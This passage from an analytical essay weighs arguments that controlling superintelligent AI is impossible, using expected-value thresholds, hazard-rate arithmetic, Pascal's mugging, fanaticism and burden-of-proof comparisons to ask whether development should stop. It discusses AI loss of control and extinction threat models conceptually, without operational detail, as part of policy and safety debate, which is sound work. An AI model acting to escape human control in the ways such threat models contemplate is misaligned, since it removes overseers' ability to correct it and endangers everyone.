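Suppose *V* is ten times *S*. Building is then justified only if the chance of success is above 10%. Landry puts that chance at 0. Someone who is 99.9% confident that the problem is impossible should put it at 0.1% at most, and someone who is 91% confident should put it at 9% at most. All three estimates are below 10%, so all three people should want developers to stop.

People can reach the same answer while being much less confident that control is impossible. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that control is possible, but only a 10% chance that developers would find a method if one exists, puts *q* at 5%. Yudkowsky's guess that nobody would solve the problem in time supports stopping in the same way.

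The answer depends heavily on how much better the controlled future would be.

| *V* ÷ *S* | Building needs a chance of success above | Credence in impossibility that is enough to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.999 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.999999 |

So the small remaining doubt can matter, but only to people who think the benefits of a controlled superintelligence would be enormous. Some people expect everyone now alive to die of old age or disease without advanced AI, and they hope a controlled superintelligence would prevent those deaths and fill other galaxies with happy people.

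Counting failure as 0 is also crude. Landry estimates less than 500 years until extinction, which could leave time for several generations to live good lives. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might therefore want the AI even if they were certain that Landry was right.

A belief can also be secure enough for one choice but not for another. Weatherson (2024), in *Rationality*, describes Coraline, who has read in a reliable book that the Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415. Suppose a bet pays her $1 if the book is right and costs her $10 if it is wrong. She should accept if her credence is above 10/11, or about 0.91. If losing would cost her a billion dollars instead, she would need a credence above 0.999999999. Weatherson says that neither memory nor history books are that reliable.

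Ellen writes in *Designing for perpetual control* that people cannot stake humanity on a "shred of hope" that a physical law is false. If *V* is ten times *S*, he is right, because a one in a million chance is far below 10%. But Christiano could agree with this and still call "100%" an exaggeration.

### Whether to keep funding control research

Ellen also wants money moved out of control research if an impossibility result is verified. A credence of 0.91 and one of 0.999 can lead to different decisions about that funding.

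An example with invented figures shows why. *V* is again ten times *S*, and developers who build now have a 1 in 10 chance of finding a control method if one exists. A funder can spend $100 million on either research or campaigning. Research would raise the chance of finding a method, if one exists, by 1 percentage point, and finding one would let people have *V* instead of *S*. Campaigning would raise the chance that governments stop development by 0.1 percentage points.

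| Credence that control is impossible | Gain from research | Gain from campaigning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 0.0081 *S* | 0.0009 *S* |
| 0.999 | 0.00009 *S* | 0.001 *S* |
| 1 | 0 | 0.001 *S* |

At 0.91, research does about nine times as much good as campaigning, and at 0.999, campaigning does about eleven times as much good as research. The two are equal at about 0.989. On these figures, Ellen doesn't need certainty to justify moving the money to campaigning, but he needs more confidence than he would to oppose building.

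The difference between 0.999 and 1 matters when the money need not come from the campaign. Someone certain that control is impossible should give research nothing, but someone at 0.999 should still spend the $100 million on it if *S* is worth more than about $1.1 trillion, around 1% of what the world produces in a year. Ellen could answer that control research does harm by helping developers build faster or by reassuring the public. That may be true, but the objection would apply even if control were possible.

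Ellen has also compared the situation with the CAP theorem, a result about databases spread over several computers. Engineers wanted every user to see the latest data, every request to get an answer, and the system to keep working when the network splits. The theorem shows that no design can guarantee all three. Ellen says engineers complained, then began designing systems that would fail in the least bad way. He thinks the least bad way to fail with AI is to give up machines that run themselves.

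The comparison is good, but it also shows that research can continue after an impossibility theorem. Database engineers learned which requirement to relax and by how much. Similarly, a theorem about self-sufficient AI could make it more useful to study AI that depends on people for parts and power.

Whether the problem is strictly impossible matters most for deciding how long a ban on smarter-than-human AI should last. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that they would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. They oppose rushing because they think it would destroy the benefits. People who share that view have a reason to keep looking for a safe method during a ban and to lift the ban if they find one, but someone with a credence of exactly 1 in impossibility has no reason to do either.

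### Survival over long periods

Ellen's argument gets much of its force from time. If only a tiny fraction of the ways in which a learning machine could change are safe, he asks, won't it end up on an unsafe path eventually? This depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe in a given period if none has happened before it. With hazards *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, the chance of surviving *n* periods is

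(1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … × (1 − *h*ₙ)

With a constant hazard of 1% a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, and it tends to 0 after that. But if the hazard is 1% for the whole of the first century and halves every century, the chance of surviving forever is about 98%. Even if the hazard starts at 1% a year and halves every century, that chance is about 13%.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's October 2008 post *Beyond the Reach of God*, Zubon claimed that anyone whose chance of persisting forever isn't 1 has a chance of 0, because any risk, however small, eventually comes up in infinitely many trials. Another commenter replied that this seems to assume the risks in different periods are independent, and that some process might make the chance of destruction fall exponentially. The reply is right about the falling risk, but the problem isn't the assumption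 of independence, since independent risks can also shrink fast enough to leave some chance of surviving forever.

If no single hazard is 100%, the chance of surviving forever is above zero exactly when the hazards have a finite sum. Keeping the *n*th hazard below 1/*n* is not enough, though a later commenter thought it was. For example, if the *n*th hazard is 1/(*n* + 1), the chance of surviving *n* periods is also 1/(*n* + 1), which tends to 0. If the *n*th hazard is 1/(*n* + 1)², the chance of surviving forever is one half.

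A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a forum post about extinction risk, observes that in computing, each extra unit of resources can roughly halve the chance of an error. If safeguards worked the same way, adding one unit of protection every century would shrink the hazard fast enough to keep the total risk finite. But the commenter expects most of the danger to come from cases where the safeguards are correlated. As with majority voting, a shared flaw would then set a lower limit on the hazard, and if that limit never falls, the chance of surviving forever is 0.

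Ellen would presumably say that selection among artificial parts produces such a lower limit. He may be right, but the passage of time isn't evidence for it. He needs the premise that control can't keep up, and the arithmetic can only be used to work out what follows if that premise is true.

"Forever" is also an odd standard for choosing between building AI and stopping, because people without AI face hazards too, from asteroids, supervolcanoes and eventually the Sun. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall calculated in 2019 that if natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of ending humanity each year, our species would have had less than a one in a million chance of surviving its roughly 200,000 years. The real risk is therefore probably lower, which is reassuring for the next few millennia, but any constant annual risk eventually leads to extinction. A fair comparison uses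 the same period for both choices, and Ellen's practical horizon of hundreds of years is sensible.

### Doubt about the hazard rate

The discussion so far has assumed a known hazard rate, but nobody knows the rate for AI. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* describes a mistake people make when the rate is unknown. Experts had put the chance of nuclear war in the next year at around 1%, and an article inferred that the chance over 100 years was more than 50%. This inference treats each year as a separate toss of the same coin, which the post calls an unreasonable assumption.

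If the hazard of war is known to be 1% a year, the chance of war within a century is 63%. An expert might instead think the yearly hazard is equally likely to be 0 or 2%. She would also put the chance of war next year at 1%, but her chance of war within a century should be 43%. Long-run survival is more likely under her uncertainty than under a known 1% hazard, because the hazard may be low in every year.

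A small doubt can have a surprisingly large effect. Suppose someone is 99% sure that a self-sufficient AI would bring a constant hazard of 1% a year and gives the other 1% to a hazard of zero. Their chance of surviving 1,000 years is

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.00004 ≈ 0.01

This is over 200 times the chance for someone certain of the 1% hazard. Almost all of it comes from the 1% credence that the hazard is zero. If the 1,000 years passed safely, Bayes' rule would raise that credence to more than 99%.

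A 1% chance of success is still far too low for someone who requires 10%, so building remains a bad bet for them. It would be enough if *V* were 500 times *S*, because the threshold would then be 0.2%. So a 1% doubt can dominate a long-range forecast, as Bayesians say, but Ellen is right that it may not change the decision.

### "There's still a chance"

Ellen suspects rationalists of using small doubts as what he calls a wishful workaround. His example is Yudkowsky, who, in Ellen's paraphrase, claimed that there is some tiny probability of undiscovered physical laws that would make immortality possible. A very similar remark appears in the reply to Zubon, whose author called physics discoveries that allow survival forever improbable but would not give them a probability of zero.

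Ellen adds that immortality would require escaping the heat death of the universe, and so overcoming entropy. But in 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a way for a civilisation to last forever without breaking the second law of thermodynamics. In a universe that cools forever, the civilisation could think more and more slowly and hibernate for longer and longer, so a finite store of energy would be enough for infinitely many thoughts.

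Creative Nonfiction's *The Illusion of Immortality in a Physical Universe* describes Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman's reply that quantum mechanics puts an ultimate limit on such a civilisation. The dispute is partly about whether discrete energy losses can stay smaller than the energy needed to keep the system alive. Dyson still hoped to find a design that avoids the limit. The accelerating expansion of the universe makes this harder because it keeps the surroundings from cooling to absolute zero. Ellen is probably right about the outcome, but the obstacle isn't simply the second law.

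Yudkowsky also seems a poor example of someone who thinks wishfully about tiny chances. In "But There's Still A Chance, Right?", a January 2008 essay, he recalls telling a man who doubted evolution that humans and chimpanzees share most of their DNA. The man suggested that this was a coincidence. Yudkowsky put the odds against that at something like 2 to the power of 750 million to one, and the man replied with the question in the essay's title.

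Yudkowsky admits that he can't defend his figure as a credence, because people who calculate odds like that are wrong far more often than the odds imply. But he still finds the man's answer funny. He thinks people sort chances into "none" and "tiny but worth keeping track of", and that calculating a number makes even a negligible chance feel worth keeping track of.

In "Absolute Authority", from the same month, Yudkowsky describes people who say that scientists' theories are merely opinions because scientists can't know anything for certain. He thinks these people divide sources into those they can trust completely and those they may as well throw away, so a scientist who admits to any doubt loses all credibility with them. He replies that degrees of confidence matter, and that scientists are worth trusting partly because they change their minds.

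This is close to Ellen's complaint about nitpicking, and it also bears on Landry's reading of Christiano. Someone who takes "I am not 100% certain" to mean "an inventor might well manage it" makes the same all-or-nothing mistake as the man who doubted evolution, though Landry draws the opposite conclusion and insists on 100%.

### Tiny chances of enormous value

If the prize *V* can grow without limit, expected value has the awkward consequence that a large enough *V* makes building the better choice, however small *q* is. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) quotes a similar calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who estimated that civilisations descended from ours might support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. Even if that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, reducing the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would still save 10³⁰ lives on average.

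Yudkowsky showed in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) how a swindler could exploit such reasoning. A few symbols can describe a gigantic number. In the notation he uses, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and adding one arrow gives 3^^^3, a tower of exponents with about 7.6 trillion levels. If people give simpler hypotheses higher probabilities, the extra arrow makes the swindler's promise only slightly less probable but vastly more valuable. Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* turns this into a dialogue in which an unarmed mugger promises Pascal a huge but finite reward, and Pascal hands over his wallet.

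Most people would keep the wallet, but it is hard to say why. In a 2022 paper, Hayden Wilkinson defended what he calls fanaticism, the view that for any guaranteed good outcome and any probability above 0, some finite prize is large enough that having that probability of winning it is better than the guaranteed outcome. His main example uses Dyson's idea. A donor can spend $2,000 on bed nets and certainly save one life, or fund research into running minds on an exotic form of matter that may be common in the far future. The research will almost certainly fail, but if it works, blissful lives could continue indefinitely.

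Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism face worse problems, such as ranking almost identical gambles very differently. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas reached a related result. They imagine a dying woman with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil repeatedly offers to multiply the years by ten if she accepts a 0.1% reduction in her chance of getting any. Each swap looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 swaps her chance of getting any extra life is about 2 in 10²².

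steven0461 and Yudkowsky, in *Lifespan Dilemma*, describe a similar chain that ends in near-certain death. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory has to accept one of three things. It can follow the chain to the end. It can refuse some swap, and so pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. Or it can deny that if *A* is better than *B* and *B* is better than *C*, then *A* is better than *C*.

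Bradley Monton would refuse, because he argued in 2019 that people should treat sufficiently small probabilities as 0, with each person choosing the cut-off within reason. This is close to Cournot's principle, but it concerns what to do rather than what will happen. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon had suggested a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day.

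Any cut-off for ignoring small risks is hard to apply to a risk that recurs. Suppose a society ignores an extinction risk of just under 1 in 10,000 a year because each year's risk is negligible. It has about a 63% chance of dying out within 10,000 years. It could apply the cut-off to the whole period instead, but then it would need a rule for which risks to group together.

*Exceeding Expectations* uses a different principle. One option is better than another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely. Suppose stopping gives *S* for certain and building has a 0.1% chance of success. Stopping is more likely to reach *S* but building is more likely to reach *V*, so neither is better by this test alone, and people may stop however large *V* is. The test permits fewer choices when people are very uncertain how much value the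 rest of the universe contains.

Philosophers also worry that an unlikely moral theory could dominate a decision in this way. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) calls a method fanatical to degree *k* if theories with no more than *k* of a person's credence can dominate the choice. Maximising expected value is fanatical in this sense, and so is looking only at the worst case, because any sufficiently pessimistic theory can then determine the choice. Choosing the option with the highest median value avoids the problem completely.

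The median is too crude for decisions about AI, though. Someone who decides by the median and gives control a 51% chance of success would build AI even if success were only slightly better than *S*, because the 49% chance of extinction doesn't affect the median.

People can make decisions about most risks from AI without settling all this. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely prevent or insure against risks of one in a million. A 9% or even 0.1% chance that control is possible is far larger than the chance that the mugger in Pascal's mugging will keep his promise. The chance that conservation of energy fails in a way that rescues an AI project is much closer to the mugger's.

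Even a committed fanatic has little reason to build now. If control is possible, people can stop, look for a method and build later, and still gain most of the enormous value. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, for someone who adds up the value of all future lives, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. But the fanatic can't accept a ban that nobody could ever lift. So the argument from enormous stakes and tiny probabilities counts against Landry's certainty, but only weakly against stopping.

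### Who has to prove what

In effect, Ellen's burden of proof requires AI developers to show that *q* exceeds *S*/*V* before they start, and the default is to stop. Governments already use rules like this. Since 1938, American law has required makers of new drugs to show that the drugs are safe, and since 1962 to show that they work. Regulators can refuse a drug without claiming to know that it is dangerous.

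One of Ellen's critics used the phrase differently. In an online discussion of the protest group Stop AI, he wrote that people who want to demonstrate a scientific fact have to communicate it in a clear and standard way. Otherwise, a writer could produce something inscrutable and then claim that nobody had refuted it. It seems reasonable to demand both that developers justify an action that could kill everyone and that Landry justify the claim that no method could ever work. If neither side meets that burden, the default is still to stop, even though impossibility is unproved.

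The French Academy of Sciences had a simpler decision to make in 1775, when it refused to examine any more proposals for perpetual motion machines. It called the machines absolutely impossible, but it also gave practical reasons for refusing, including that the search was expensive, had ruined more than one family, and had used up the fortunes and talents of mechanics who might have done useful work. Those reasons would have justified refusing even if the Academy had been only 99.9% sure that the machines were impossible. It could expect to lose almost nothing by refusing, and it saved the time it would have spent reading proposals.

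Scientists there were wrong about meteorites. A committee that included Antoine Lavoisier examined a stone that people had seen fall near Lucé in 1768, and concluded that it had not come from the sky. In 1803 Jean-Baptiste Biot investigated a fall of about 3,000 stones at L'Aigle, and his report persuaded most of the doubters. The mistake was easy to correct because stones kept falling regardless of what the experts believed. A mistaken refusal to study AI control might be harder to correct, because nobody would find a method by accident once everyone had stopped looking.

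The US Patent and Trademark Office is more open-minded than the Academy was, because it sets a very high standard of proof but specifies what evidence would meet it. According to its examiners' manual, the Office doesn't ordinarily require a model to show that a device works, "with the exception of cases involving perpetual motion". An examiner can reject such an application because the machine wouldn't work, and the inventor then has to prove otherwise.

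Joseph Newman applied for a patent on a machine that he said produced more energy than it used. After the Patent Office refused, he went to court, and the National Bureau of Standards tested his device in 1986. It put out less energy than it took in under every condition tested, and an appeals court upheld the refusal in 1989. The test was an inexpensive way to settle a dispute with someone who doubted conservation of energy, and the engineers didn't need to doubt it themselves to run the test.

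AI developers couldn't meet the same standard in the same way. An inventor can put a wheel on an examiner's desk, and if it fails, it stops. Nobody can show a regulator an AI that has been safe for 500 years, and a failed demonstration might be deadly. A licensing rule for AI would have to rely on arguments, tests of weaker systems and designs that limit the damage. The lack of a safe and conclusive demonstration is a good reason for a strict default, even if nobody is certain that the application must fail.

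### Certainty in a campaign

Landry defended "100%" as a way to get a reaction, and a campaigner might do the same. But Ellen also asks other researchers to verify the argument. On Levi's view, anyone already certain of it has no more reason to wait for the results than people who believed Iraq had weapons had to wait for the inspectors.

Weatherson's reasons for no longer taking a belief for granted include high stakes and the small effort needed to reopen the question. Both favour checking Landry's argument, because human survival is at stake and a few months of a logician's time would be a small effort by comparison.

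Claims of certainty can also put off allies. In the discussion of Stop AI, one reader asked the group not to tie itself to the claim that extinction is more than 99% likely. Even its natural supporters in PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, would then have to say that they broadly agree but don't think extinction is certain. Someone who puts the risk at 20% may want the same law as someone who puts it at 99%, but if the campaign leads with the number, they will start by arguing about that.

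Another participant went further and called Landry's core arguments crankery, partly because of the talk of proof. Ellen answered that he had never claimed to have a mathematical proof, and that he and his colleagues had switched to the phrase "formal reasoning" because of this kind of misunderstanding. Someone else doubted the 99% but thought Ellen's work worth exploring. Ellen also accepted that people without time to assess the argument may rely on their usual filters for weak claims, as long as they stay open to someone else checking it.

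In experiments published in 2007, Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues asked people to judge witnesses in a mock trial. At first, participants found the more confident witness more credible. But when both witnesses turned out to have made a mistake, participants preferred the one who had been less sure about the mistaken detail. Courtroom testimony differs from AI policy, but a campaign that claims certainty runs a similar risk. Ellen's illustration from Gödel's theorem was false as he worded it, and a reader who notices that will trust a claim of 100% certainty less than one that allowed for error.
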